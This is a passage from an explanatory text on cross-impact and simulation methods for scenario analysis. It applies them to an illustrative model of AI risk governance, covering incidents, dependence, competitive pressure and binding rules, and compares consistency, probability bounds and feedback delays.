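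This result is compatible with the previous section, where binding rules had by far the strongest total influence on incidents. Total influence measures the strength of a factor's effect, while the intervention shows whether that effect is enough to move the system out of a state that the other factors support. A government deciding where to act needs to know both.

### What Weimer-Jehle proved

The 2009 paper proves about a dozen properties of these matrices, and several matter in practice. Adding the same number to all the scores that one state gives to another factor's states doesn't change the result, because only the differences between those scores count. Multiplying every score that one factor receives by the same positive number doesn't change it either. A lawyer can therefore score all the influences on rules using larger numbers than an engineer uses for all the influences on incidents.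 This works only if one person, or one standard, covers the whole column of scores that a factor receives.

A cross-impact matrix may have no consistent scenario. It always has at least one if it is symmetric, meaning that the two factors in every pair influence each other equally, but it usually has none if those two influences are equal in size but opposite in sign. Real matrices lie between these extremes, but one with strong balancing loops may well produce only cycles.

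In the illustrative result, "all low" is consistent because "all high" is. The rule we used to fill in the missing scores makes them mirror images, so that a low state always does the opposite of a high state. With such scores, the opposite of every consistent scenario is also consistent. We therefore learn nothing about AI from the second scenario that we didn't learn from the first.

The most general result is that CIB can represent any system with a finite number of states. Weimer-Jehle shows this by building the logical operations NOT and AND out of scores, and these two operations are enough to build a universal computer. The AND construction can also represent an influence that depends on a third factor, as when incidents lead to strict rules only while competitive pressure is low. In this example, high incidents and low pressure each give strict rules +1, low incidents and high pressure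 each give them −2, and lax rules get the opposite scores. Strict rules then total +2 when both conditions hold, −1 when only one does and −4 when neither does.

Once other factors also act on rules, their scores can upset these totals, so the analyst may need to add an auxiliary factor that stands for the combined condition. In his book, Weimer-Jehle handles such cases more simply, with one matrix for each state of the third factor. Either way, experts have to notice the dependence first, since the theorem guarantees only that a suitable matrix exists and not that a panel will write it.

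### A check on the IPCC's emissions scenarios

The best-known application tested scenarios that others had already written. Climate researchers widely used the forty scenarios in the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which were organised around four main storylines about population, economy and technology. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) asked whether the assumptions in each storyline were consistent with each other and whether the set had left out any important kind of future.

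They scored how the elements of the storylines influence one another, then used CIB to rate the consistency of the four storylines and to rank a very large number of other combinations of those elements. The four storylines varied widely in consistency. The ranking also showed that the IPCC's set underrepresented storylines in which development is highly carbon-intensive.

This is good evidence that intuition misses combinations. The original set was large but included few carbon-intensive futures, which matter a great deal for climate policy. It isn't evidence that a carbon-intensive future was likely, because counting consistent combinations doesn't measure their probability, and the scores were themselves judgements. A defender of the IPCC's storylines could dispute the scores, but would have to name the one that is wrong, which is harder to do when comparing two intuitive stories.

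### Making large matrices computable

Ten factors with three states each have 59,049 possible combinations, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Analysts who can't check every combination can run succession from a random sample of starting points and collect the scenarios where it ends. A larger sample gives them more confidence that they have found all such scenarios, but doesn't prove it.

Shrinking the problem is often better. Analysts can leave out a factor that influences no others and work out its state afterwards. They can also split a matrix that has few links between its parts. Suppose ten global factors act on ten national ones but not the other way round. The analyst first solves the global matrix, then solves the national one once for each consistent global scenario. With three such scenarios, this takes 4 × 59,049 = 236,196 checks instead of 3.5 billion.

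The difficulty is that small parts of a system usually do affect the whole a little. Schweizer and Kurniawan developed an efficient method for matrices in which many influences are negligible. Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha (2019), in *Large-scale scenarios as ‘boundary conditions’*, allow for weak influences from the smaller scale and ask when a large-scale scenario is firm enough to withstand them. If it is, the analyst can treat the large-scale system as a single factor whose states are its firm scenarios.

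Their test is modeled on annealing, in which a metal is heated and then cooled slowly so that it settles. It starts from a consistent scenario and sets a threshold for each factor. It then takes every combination in which each changed factor has moved to a state whose support is lower by no more than that factor's threshold. It runs succession from each combination and records where the system settles. In an invented example with three factors (trade, security and economic performance), 4 of 36 combinations were consistent. With a threshold of 3, these four merged into two pairs. One pair combined stagnation with nationalist trade policy, and the other combined moderate growth with mixed or free trade.

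The same test shows that, in the illustrative matrix, the scenarios with everything high and everything low merge at a threshold of 2. In the high scenario, support for the high state exceeds support for the low state by 6 for capability, 2 for competitive pressure, 6 for dependence, 4 for incidents and 10 for rules, so this threshold lets only competitive pressure change. If it falls, succession ends with everything low, and if it rises in the low scenario, succession ends with everything high. A hospital group therefore couldn't safely treat either scenario as a fixed background in its planning.

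### Does consistent mean plausible?

CIB lets planners leave out any combination whose factors push one another into other states, because such a combination is not expected to last. The Cascade Institute accordingly describes the results as possible stable futures, though unstable combinations can also do a lot of damage.

At step 1 of the path in the table above, for example, capability, pressure, dependence and incidents are all high while rules are still lax. CIB rejects this combination by a wide margin, since strict rules have 10 points more support than lax ones. But incidents take two years to affect rules in the illustrative matrix, so the system would stay in this state for about that long, with grave harm and little legal protection. A panel that published only the two consistent scenarios would leave out the period that most needs a plan. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic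 Risk Assessment* (2022) also objects that methods without probabilities are a poor basis for risk estimates, which should err on the high side.

Some combinations last much longer even though the wider system works against them. Kemp-Benedict and colleagues give the example of the Scandinavian welfare states. They think the present global context favours a neoliberal model more strongly, but the welfare states have persisted because their institutions support one another. A country could keep strict AI rules in the same way while its neighbours had lax ones, but a matrix with a single worldwide factor for rules would not show this.

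One reply from proponents is to report the succession path along with its end, so that readers see the transitional states. This helps, but a path without durations doesn't show whether a bad state lasts a month or a decade. Versions of CIB with time steps are meant to fill that gap. Another reply is to define factors as trends over the horizon, such as "incidents rise over the next five years", so that a scenario describes a whole period instead of its final state. That makes the consistency rule easier to defend, but it hides what happens within the period.

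A third reply is to tolerate slight inconsistency. Since the scores are rough, a small violation may only reflect an expert's choice of 2 over 1, and Weimer-Jehle treats inconsistencies below a threshold as insignificant. In the illustrative matrix, the two scenarios that come closest to consistency violate the rule by 4 points. One has capability, pressure, dependence and rules high but incidents low, a future where people rely on AI and strict rules keep it safe. The other is its mirror image. The dangerous transitional scenarios violate the rule by 10 and 12 points. Tolerance is a sensible allowance for rough scores, but it doesn't solve the problem of transitions, because it would admit the most hopeful future long before the most dangerous ones.

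### How much depends on the scores and the states

The illustrative result holds under a change of scale, but two one-point changes in the judgements are enough to overturn it. Suppose the panel decides that rules reduce competitive pressure strongly instead of moderately (−3 instead of −2), and that capability raises it only weakly (+1 instead of +2). Either change alone leaves both scenarios consistent, with the two states of pressure tied. Together they leave no consistent scenario, and succession from "all high" repeats an eight-step cycle without settling. Strict rules lower pressure, then capability and dependence fall, then incidents, and finally the rules become lax. Pressure then rises again, and the other factors rise after it in the same order.

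The results also depend on how we divide each factor into states. If we give each factor a middle state that neither exerts nor receives any influence, there are 243 combinations and three consistent scenarios. In the new scenario, every factor is in its middle state, so no factor influences another. In Weimer-Jehle's example of five acquaintances, one of the two consistent scenarios likewise has everybody indifferent. Such a scenario might describe a real equilibrium, or it might exist only because somebody added a neutral state.

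The mirror-image rule has the most serious effect. Suppose that only high states exert influence, so that strict rules prevent incidents but lax rules don't cause them. A third scenario then becomes consistent, with strict rules and every other factor low. Nothing pushes the rules either way, so they stay strict and hold the other factors down. Holding competitive pressure low also no longer determines the outcome, because a scenario with the other four factors high becomes consistent too, with the two states of capability tied. A government that relied on the mirrored matrix would overlook a stable future with strict rules and overestimate what it could achieve by reducing competition.

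Weimer-Jehle's book has a section on portfolios that contain only two opposite extremes, and acknowledges that CIB studies people's mental models of reality, not reality itself. In the illustrative case, the remedy is to ask experts for all 80 scores instead of deriving them from 20, even though 20 are much easier to collect.

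## The case for attaching probabilities to scenarios

From the illustrative matrix, CIB yields two consistent scenarios and rejects 30 combinations, but it doesn't indicate how likely any of them is. Anyone deciding whether a risk is tolerable needs that information. Ahti Salo and three colleagues argue in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that methods without probabilities are therefore unreliable for decisions about safety.

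### Why discarded scenarios matter

Their argument starts with the two errors a regulator can make. Approving a dangerous nuclear waste repository can kill people, while rejecting a safe one means spending money on needless precautions. Because the first error can be far worse, regulators often require conservative estimates, which may exceed the true risk but must not fall below it.

The next step is arithmetic. The total probability of unacceptable harm is a sum over all scenarios:

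P(harm) = Σₛ P(harm | s) × P(s)

Here P(s) is the probability of scenario s, and P(harm | s) is the probability of harm if s occurs. No term can be negative, so leaving scenarios out can only lower the total, unless the analyst raises the remaining terms to compensate.

Cross-impact balance (CIB) analysis leaves out nearly all possible combinations of factor states because they are inconsistent. In one of Weimer-Jehle's examples, four factors have three states each and a fifth has four, and only 3 of the 324 combinations are consistent. Salo and colleagues construct two small cross-impact matrices that have no consistent scenarios. An analyst who added up the risk over only the consistent scenarios would omit 321 combinations in the first example and have nothing to add up in the other two.

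The following numbers, which are illustrative, show how much this can matter for AI:

| Scenarios | Probability | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five factors high | 0.45 | 2% | 0.0090 |
| All five factors low | 0.40 | 0.1% | 0.0004 |
| The other 30 together | 0.15 | 10% | 0.0150 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0244 |

The inconsistent scenarios, which include the dangerous transitional ones, have only 15 per cent of the probability here but more than 60 per cent of the risk. If we treated the two consistent scenarios as the only possibilities and scaled their probabilities to sum to 1, the calculated risk would be 0.011, less than half the true total.

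Salo and colleagues concede that analysts using CIB can avoid making a system look too safe by deliberately adding dangerous scenarios and allowing for the ones they leave out. But they object that CIB provides no theory for deciding whether such an allowance is large enough. They also accept that this lack of theory matters less when the aim is to help an organisation learn.

The point about matrices without consistent scenarios is weaker, since it is useful to know that a system keeps cycling. Consistent scenarios also serve a different purpose, and nobody has to add up risks over them, but a regulator who uses CIB then needs another method to estimate the risk.

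### Gordon and Hayward's random runs

Cross-impact analysis began with probabilities. In Gordon and Hayward's 1968 program, every event had an initial probability of happening by a certain date. Whenever event j happened, the program adjusted the probability of every event i that was still undecided. Their formula was quadratic and can be written as:

Pᵢ′ = Pᵢ + k × S × ((t − tⱼ) / t) × Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)

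- Pᵢ is the probability of event i before the adjustment, and Pᵢ′ is its probability afterwards.
- k is +1 if event j makes event i more likely, and −1 if it makes it less likely.
- S is the strength of the influence, from 0 to 1.
- t is the time from now to the date for which the analysts want probabilities.
- tⱼ is the time from now until event j happens.

The fraction (t − tⱼ)/t is the share of the period that remains after event j, so an early event has nearly its full effect and one at the end has none. The fraction is an early, rough way to account for lags. The last term, Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ), keeps the result between 0 and 1.

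Suppose a high level of incidents has a probability of 0.10 over ten years, and high dependence raises that probability with a strength of 0.8. If dependence becomes high in year 4, the new probability is 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.143. If it becomes high only in year 9, the probability rises only to 0.107.

Gordon and Hayward chose the formula partly for convenience and didn't insist on it. It works poorly for rare events because even an immediate influence of full strength raises a probability of 0.10 only to 0.19. No single influence can double a probability, but some causes of catastrophe may well do more.

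Gordon's 1994 account uses odds instead, meaning the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In one of his examples, a second event raises the probability of the first from 0.25 to 0.60, which multiplies the first event's odds by 4.5, from 0.33 to 1.5. Odds have no upper limit, which removes the ceiling on rare events.

In each run, the program picks an event at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the event's current probability, the event happens. The program then multiplies the odds of the other events, using one set of ratios if the event happened and another if it didn't, and repeats these steps until it has gone through every event. After many runs, the share of runs in which an event happened becomes its new probability. To test a policy, the analyst changes an initial probability and repeats the runs.

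Gordon's example from the chemical industry shows a problem with this procedure. The initial probability of declining returns on conventional research is 0.20, and it rises to 0.40 if the government intervenes more in innovation. But when he makes the intervention certain and runs the matrix, the probability rises only to 0.29. This is likely because the order of events is random. In about half of the runs, the program calculates the outcome for research returns before it reaches the intervention, which then has no effect on them. The other results of this test also lie about halfway between the initial and conditional probabilities. A user who took 0.29 as the probability under the policy would see less than half of the increase that the experts had stated.

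Roponen and Salo (2023) point out in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* that random runs also estimate rare scenarios poorly. A scenario with a probability of one in 10,000 will be missing from about nine in ten sets of 1,000 runs, even if it would do the most harm.

### Checking that probabilities fit together

Probabilities must satisfy rules that scores from −3 to +3 do not, so some combinations of probability estimates cannot all be correct. To illustrate, suppose a panel gives a high level of incidents a probability of 0.10 and high dependence a probability of 0.50 over the same horizon. One member then estimates a 0.30 chance of high incidents if dependence is high. These estimates are inconsistent, because the last two imply that the probability of high incidents is at least 0.15 (0.50 × 0.30).

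The estimate of 0.30 for the probability of high incidents given high dependence can't be right. High dependence has a probability of 0.50, so the two would occur together with a probability of 0.15, which is more than the 0.10 the panel gave high incidents overall. The probability of high incidents given high dependence can be at most 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20, and it reaches that limit only if high incidents never occur without high dependence.

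Gordon derives such limits from the rule that the probability of event A is an average over the futures with and without event B:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B)

Setting the last probability to its extreme values of 1 and 0 gives:

(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(B) ≤ P(A | B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

If the lower limit is negative, as it is here, zero takes its place.

Suppose the member now says 0.18, which is allowed. The same rule then fixes the chance of high incidents without high dependence. It must be 0.02, because 0.50 × 0.18 + 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.10. All four combinations now have a probability:

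| | High incidents | Low incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dependence | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Low dependence | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The probability of high dependence and high incidents together is 0.09. If the two were independent, it would be 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, so an analyst who multiplied the separate estimates would understate the joint probability by almost half. The member has also implied that dependence is high in nine out of ten futures with high incidents, which the panel may want to reconsider.

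A panel that insists on 0.30 must change another probability. It could raise the probability of high incidents to at least 0.15, or lower the probability of high dependence to at most one third. Gordon leaves the choice to the participants and thinks that what they learn from making this choice is one of the main benefits of the exercise.

These limits don't catch every contradiction. In his chemical example, greater use of plastics raises the probability of government intervention from 0.20 to 0.30, while intervention lowers the probability of greater plastics use from 0.15 to 0.10. Both judgements lie within the limits, but the first puts the probability of both events occurring at 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, and the second puts it at 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, set out requirements for an admissible set of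 probabilities and expressed misgivings about how practitioners were using them.

The two judgements about plastics make sense as causal claims, since more plastic leads to regulation, which then limits plastic. But conditional probabilities only describe how often two things occur together, and if A makes B more likely in this sense, B must also make A more likely.

### From pairs to all scenarios

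There are usually far too many scenarios for experts to estimate the probability of each one directly. Salo and colleagues therefore ask how many times more likely one state becomes if we know that another factor is in a certain state. The answer is the *cross-impact multiplier*:

C = P(A | B) / P(A) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

A multiplier of 1 means the two states are independent. In the example above, the multiplier for high dependence and high incidents is 0.18 / 0.10 = 1.8. It is the same in both directions, so experts need to judge each pair of states only once. Roponen and Salo add that people seem better at judging relative sizes than at giving absolute numbers. Unlike a score of +2, a multiplier also has a definite meaning, so analysts can in principle compare it with how often the states later occur together.

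Roponen and Salo's method calculates the probabilities of all the scenarios, which together form the joint distribution. It derives them from experts' statements about single states and pairs of states by solving a series of optimisation problems. The calculation uses partial scenarios, which fix the states of only some factors. The probability of a partial scenario is the sum of the probabilities of all the full scenarios that contain it. Unlike random runs, the method always gives the same probabilities for the same statements, and it covers rare scenarios as well as common ones.

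Roponen and Salo designed their method to produce a single distribution even when a panel's statements contradict one another. An optimiser can generally do this by finding the possible probabilities that depart least from the statements. If a panel says 0.10 for high incidents, 0.50 for high dependence and 2.5 for the multiplier, at least one of these numbers must change, because with high dependence at 0.50 the multiplier can't exceed 2. Leaving the change to the optimiser saves a lot of argument, but it also removes the opportunity to learn, which Gordon values, unless the analyst tells the panel which judgements the result departs from and by how much.

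The earlier method of Salo and colleagues prevents contradictions instead. Before each new question, the computer calculates the lowest and highest answers that are consistent with the earlier ones, and the expert chooses within that range. The drawback is that early answers restrict later ones, even though the early answers are no more likely to be right.

Roponen and Salo applied their method to the effects of 3D printing on the Finnish Defence Forces, where possible uses include new ways of making equipment and supplying spare parts. They turned the resulting probabilities into a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors depend on which, with conditional probabilities attached. Users can fix the state of one factor and see how the probabilities of the others change. They report that the study helped to explore alternative futures and gave insights into how the Defence Forces could benefit.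 This is evidence that the method is workable and that its developers found the results useful, but it doesn't show that the probabilities were accurate.

### Association is not influence

A multiplier has only one value for each pair of states, while the illustrative matrix has two scores for each pair of factors. A multiplier therefore can't represent the balancing loop between serious incidents and binding rules, because it would have to be both above and below 1.

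Reading the multiplier as a causal effect could seriously mislead a legislature. If most countries adopt strict rules only after serious incidents, strict rules and many incidents will often occur together, and their multiplier may be well above 1. Someone who read it as an effect would conclude that strict rules cause incidents. Salo and colleagues state clearly that the multiplier need not reflect a causal relationship, but people who want to know what a new law would do are asking a causal question.

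Adding dates to the factors can solve part of the problem. The panel could replace "incidents" with "incidents before 2029" and "incidents from 2029 to 2033", and do the same for rules. Early incidents could then be associated with later rules, and those rules with fewer incidents afterwards. Roponen and Salo also allow a factor whose states are the possible dates of an event. But splitting all five illustrative factors into two periods would increase the number of scenarios from 32 to 1,024, and the number of pairs of factors from 10 to 45.

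### Can experts supply the numbers?

Many sceptics doubt that a unique event can have a meaningful probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, trace this doubt to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. They report the reply that every event is unique in some respects, so whether we have relevant experience depends on which earlier events we compare it with. They also show that better forecasters, psychological interventions, statistical adjustments and finer response scales can make forecasts of unique geopolitical events more accurate.

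This answer is good for questions such as whether two countries will sign a trade deal, where forecasters soon find out whether they were right. It is much less convincing for a first catastrophe caused by AI. Experts could compare it with industrial accidents, pandemics or financial crises, and each comparison might lead to a very different probability. An expert who says 2 per cent after reading about one of these and 15 per cent after reading about another doesn't have a stable probability for the panel to record. Gordon himself says it hasn't been proved that conditional probabilities are more accurate than the initial ones.

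In 2017, James Derbyshire listed seven concerns about probabilistic scenarios. Roponen and Salo think that their method partly addresses three of them. One is the need to list all possible outcomes before assigning probabilities, and they reply that analysts can add factors or subdivide states later. They concede that better computation can't readily resolve the other four, which include subjectivity, crucial decisions and changes in the system itself over time, but they hope that careful elicitation of judgements can help. Changes in the system are an especially difficult problem for AI, because experience with one generation of AI systems may not help much in predicting how the next will behave.

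Even perfect answers about pairs would not settle the joint distribution. Suppose that high competitive pressure, high dependence and lax rules each have a probability of 0.50, and that every pair is independent. The probability that all three occur together is 0.125 if the three are fully independent, 0 if rules are lax exactly when only one of the other two conditions holds, and 0.25 if rules are lax exactly when both hold or neither does. Every answer about a single factor or a pair is the same in all three cases. If the danger comes mainly from the combination of all three conditions, the panel's answers therefore leave the risk largely undetermined.

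People may also read too much precision into the result. *Value of precision* quotes a warning by Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence studies, that numerical probabilities can convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". A minister who hears that the risk is 2.44 per cent may not realise that the figure rests on a few guesses, whereas a score of +2 at least looks like a judgement.

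### Ranges instead of single figures

Defenders of probabilities can accept much of this criticism and still reply that nobody has to give a single figure. Jackson and Lawton derived bounds on the probability that several events all happen, or all fail to happen, and suggested that these bounds could replace random runs. Salo and colleagues later extended the idea to the total risk. Experts give a range for each probability or multiplier, and these ranges limit which joint distributions are possible. A computer then finds the highest and lowest total risk among the distributions that fit all the ranges.

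A regulator can use these bounds without knowing the true distribution. The system is safe enough if the upper bound is below the tolerable level, and not safe enough if the lower bound is above it. Otherwise, the analysts have to collect more information. This approach also deals with the three conditions above, since a cautious analyst would use the upper bound of 0.25.

The authors demonstrate the procedure on a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium, using figures that they call illustrative. Nine factors, such as earthquakes, water flux and cracks in the concrete, gave 1,152 scenarios. For each one, the analysts had an estimate of the chance that people would receive a radiation dose above the safety threshold. They then added information in three steps:

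| Information used | Upper bound on risk |
|---|---|
| Ranges for the probability of each state | 0.576 |
| Also ranges for multipliers between linked factors | 0.571 |
| Also near-independence of six factors that no other factor influences | 0.427 |

One statement in the second step was that a major earthquake makes fast degradation of the barriers 1.6 to 7.0 times as likely. The statements in this step barely changed the bound. Nearly all of the improvement came from the third step, where the analysts restricted every multiplier between the six factors to the range 0.995 to 1.005.

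This result is discouraging for AI because every factor in the illustrative matrix receives influences from at least three others, so no group of factors is plausibly independent. Without an assumption of independence, the bounds may stay wide however carefully the panel judges the influences.

Even moderate ranges for one pair can leave the joint probability too uncertain to settle a decision. Suppose the panel gives high incidents a probability between 0.05 and 0.15, high dependence one between 0.40 and 0.70, and their multiplier a value between 1.2 and 1.8. The probability of both together is then at least 0.05 × 0.40 × 1.2 = 0.024. It is at most 0.15, because the combination can't be more likely than high incidents alone. If the tolerable level were 0.20, the panel could stop there, but at 0.05 it would have to report that nobody knows yet whether the risk is tolerable. That answer is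 more honest than a single figure, but it leaves the government without a verdict.

Ranges don't remove the need for good judgement either. An upper bound is conservative only if the experts' ranges contain the true values, and overconfident experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The analysts also need the probability of harm in each scenario. At Dessel they could calculate these probabilities from models, but no comparable model exists for AI catastrophes.

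When such estimates are missing, Salo and colleagues suggest asking how dangerous the scenarios would have to be for the total risk to reach the tolerable level. Suppose a government will accept a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the panel agrees that the 30 inconsistent scenarios have a combined probability of at least 0.15. To stay within the government's limit, the average chance of catastrophe in those scenarios must be at most 0.01 / 0.15, or about 7 per cent, even if the two consistent scenarios carry no risk. Experts who can't give a precise figure may still be able to say whether they think the chance is that low.

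## The case for simulating feedback over time

A government may know how likely each scenario is without knowing how long it would last, whether incidents would peak before they settle, or whether new rules would take effect in time. Advocates of simulation argue that a static matrix can't answer these questions, because its cells give the direction and strength of each influence but not how much of it has taken effect at a given time. They turn the matrix into a model and run it to see how its values change from one period to the next.

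Timing matters most when harm spreads faster than institutions can learn about it. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that by the time anyone properly understands the capabilities and effects of AI systems, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare this with a pandemic, where lockdowns work best early, before the information is complete.

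### A correction that arrives late

A single quantity with a single correction is enough to show what a delay can do. Let x be the number of serious incidents above the level a government will tolerate. Each year the authorities tighten the rules enough to remove a share k of the excess shown in their latest figures, which are d years old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k × x(t − d)

A negative x means that incidents have fallen below the tolerated level, so the rules restrict AI more than the government intended. Suppose the excess was zero until a shock raised it to 100 in year 0, and that k = 0.8. The results for three values of d are:

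| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lag (d = 0) | 100 | 20 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One year (d = 1) | 100 | 100 | 20 | −60 | −76 | −28 | 33 | 55 | 29 | −15 | −38 |
| Two years (d = 2) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | −60 | −140 | −156 | −108 | 4 | 129 | 215 |

With current figures, the excess is almost gone after two years. With year-old figures, incidents overshoot the target and swing around it, but the swings shrink. With two-year-old figures, the swings grow. The full excess stays in the authorities' figures for three years, so they order a cut of 80 three times, although two cuts already remove more than 100. For the same reason, they then loosen the rules for too long. The excess reaches 215 in year 10, −320 in year 15 and 455 in year 20.

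A cross-impact matrix would look the same in all three cases. Incidents raise rules, rules reduce incidents, and the scores don't change.

Whether the swings shrink depends on both k and d. Without a lag, each year multiplies the excess by 1 − k, so it shrinks if k is between 0 and 2. For a lag of one year, substituting x(t) = zᵗ gives z² − z + k = 0. If k is above 0.25, the roots are complex and x swings. The product of the roots is k, so each has size √k, and the swings shrink only if k is below 1. For a lag of two years, the equation is z³ − z² + k = 0, and its largest roots reach size 1 when k = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. For a lag of d years, k must be below 2 sin(π / (4d + 2)) for the swings to shrink.

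| Lag d | Settles without overshooting | Settles after shrinking swings | Swings grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | k up to 1 | 1 to 2 | above 2 |
| 1 | k up to 0.25 | 0.25 to 1 | above 1 |
| 2 | k up to 0.148 | 0.148 to 0.618 | above 0.618 |
| 5 | k up to 0.067 | 0.067 to 0.285 | above 0.285 |

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, gives the corresponding rule for a quantity that changes continuously. If b is the strength of the correction and Δ is the delay, the quantity settles only if b × Δ is less than π/2. So an institution that can't get its information sooner can still avoid growing swings by correcting more gently, but a gentler correction of an AI harm leaves people exposed to it for longer.

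If the swings in this equation grow, the system won't return to its target by itself. Real swings in the number of incidents can't grow forever, and their eventual size depends on limits that the equation leaves out, such as the fact that the number can't fall below zero.

### Sudden and gradual delays

The figures in this example use a *pure delay*, in which an effect is absent for a while and then arrives in full. A law that comes into force on a fixed date works roughly like this. Many other effects build up gradually. When hospitals begin to buy a better AI system, for example, a few install it in the first months and others take years.

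The usual equation for a gradual effect is the *first-order delay*:

dy/dt = (x − y) / τ

Here x is the cause, y is the part of its effect that has arrived, and τ is the average delay. The effect always moves towards the cause at a speed proportional to the remaining gap. After a sudden and permanent change in x, the share that has arrived by time t is 1 − e^(−t/τ). For an average delay of two years, the two kinds of delay compare as follows:

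| Years after the change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure delay | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First-order delay | 0% | 39% | 63% | 78% | 86% | 95% |

Several gradual delays in a row fall between a single gradual delay and a pure delay. If a law has to pass through drafting, debate and enforcement, little happens at first and then the effect rises quickly. The more stages a modeller divides the same total delay into, the closer the result comes to a pure delay.

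The choice between a fixed delay and a first-order delay can reverse a conclusion. In a model with yearly steps, the first-order delay becomes y(t+1) = y(t) + (x(t) − y(t)) / τ. Suppose the authorities with k = 0.8 use a running average of past figures, with an average age of two years (τ = 2), instead of figures that are exactly two years old. After the same shock, the excess falls to −81 in year 5, rises to 64 in year 10 and continues to settle. With this kind of delay, the swings shrink for any k below 1, however long the average delay. A panel that records only a two-year lag therefore hasn't recorded enough to tell whether the system settles.

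### KSIM

Several tools turn a whole matrix into a model that runs over time. Julius Kane's KSIM is the one closest to cross-impact analysis. It gives every factor a value between 0 and 1, the share of its maximum, and updates all the values after each short interval h:

xⱼ(t + h) = xⱼ(t)^q, where q = (1 + h × downward push) / (1 + h × upward push)

The upward push on a factor is the sum of the positive scores it receives, each multiplied by the present value of the factor that exerts it. The downward push is the same sum for the negative scores, without their minus signs. If the upward push is stronger, q is below 1, and raising the factor's value, a number between 0 and 1, to the power q makes it larger. If the downward push is stronger, the value becomes smaller. The value always stays between 0 and 1, and it changes slowly near both ends.

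For example, suppose capability and competitive pressure in the illustrative matrix are at 0.5, dependence is at 0.3, and incidents and rules are at 0.2. The upward push on incidents is 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, and the downward push is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. With h = 0.1, q = 1.04 / 1.16 = 0.897, and incidents rise from 0.20 to 0.24.

If we continue from these values, all five factors rise towards their maximum. If rules start at 0.9 and the other four factors at 0.2, the other four fall towards zero and the rules remain strict. A factor at zero exerts no influence in KSIM, so KSIM finds this stable future, which CIB missed with mirrored scores.

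KSIM needs little more than the matrix and a starting value for each factor, which makes it suitable for workshops. Gordon mentions that Bonnicksen used EZ-IMPACT, a process based on Kane's calculation, to explore policy options with parties in dispute. Vizayakumar and Mohapatra (1989) used KSIM to test policies on health care, pollution control and pollution taxes. In *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis*, Panula-Ontto (2016) calls KSIM simple and apparently flexible, but objects that the influences stay the same for the whole projection. He also objects that the variables are so abstract that analysts find it hard to draw clear recommendations from them. The example has this second problem, because nobody has defined what it would mean for competitive pressure to reach half its maximum.

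### Fuzzy cognitive maps

A *fuzzy cognitive map* is a diagram of factors joined by arrows, each with a weight from −1 to +1. Bart Kosko introduced the method in 1986. In a common version, each factor's new value depends on its own present value and on the weighted values of the factors that influence it:

xⱼ(t+1) = f( xⱼ(t) + Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ(t) ), where f(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λs))

The function f maps any total to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets how steep the function is. Modellers repeat the calculation until the values settle or start to cycle.

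Dividing the illustrative scores by 3 turns them into weights. From the same starting values as before, the total for incidents is 0.2 + (1.6 − 0.4) / 3 = 0.6. Incidents then jump from 0.20 to 0.65 in one step with λ = 1, and to 0.95 with λ = 5. In KSIM they rose to 0.24. Part of the jump comes from f itself, since f(0) = 0.5 means that a factor that starts at zero and receives no influence would still rise to 0.5.

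For this reason the size of a single step means very little, and a step has no fixed duration. Fuzzy cognitive maps are more useful for comparing where the system settles with and without an intervention. In both these maps and KSIM, every influence starts to act at the next step, so a modeller who wants the lags from the illustrative matrix has to add them.

### System dynamics

*System dynamics*, which Jay Forrester founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s, has delays as a standard component. Its models consist of *stocks*, which are quantities that accumulate, and *flows*, which fill or drain them:

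stock(t + h) = stock(t) + h × (inflow − outflow)

Suppose 20 of 100 hospitals depend on AI for critical work, 15 more begin to each year, and 5 a year stop. After one year, 30 depend on it. If a serious incident then reduces new adoption to 8 a year, the number still rises to 33 the next year, because more hospitals start depending on AI than stop. The illustrative score of −1 from incidents to dependence could mean either fewer dependent hospitals or slower growth in their number. The difference matters because the harm from the next failure depends on how many hospitals rely on AI at the time.

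The modeller has to write an equation for every flow and choose a type of delay for every link that needs one. This takes much more work than filling in a matrix, but it allows the model to use real units, such as hospitals per year, which experts can compare with data.

Some forecasters have combined this approach with cross-impact analysis. Gordon describes *probabilistic system dynamics*, which John Stover first explored in 1975 with a simulation of Uruguay's economy. This method adds a cross-impact matrix of future events to the equations, and Gordon notes that these events may even change the model's structure. *Cross-impact analysis* (Lipinski and Tydeman, 1979) extended KSIM to include events as well as trends. In a model of AI risk, a treaty or a catastrophe could similarly change the strength of some influences partway through a run. This partly answers Panula-Ontto's complaint about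 fixed influences, provided that someone anticipates the event.

### Fast and slow loops in the illustrative matrix

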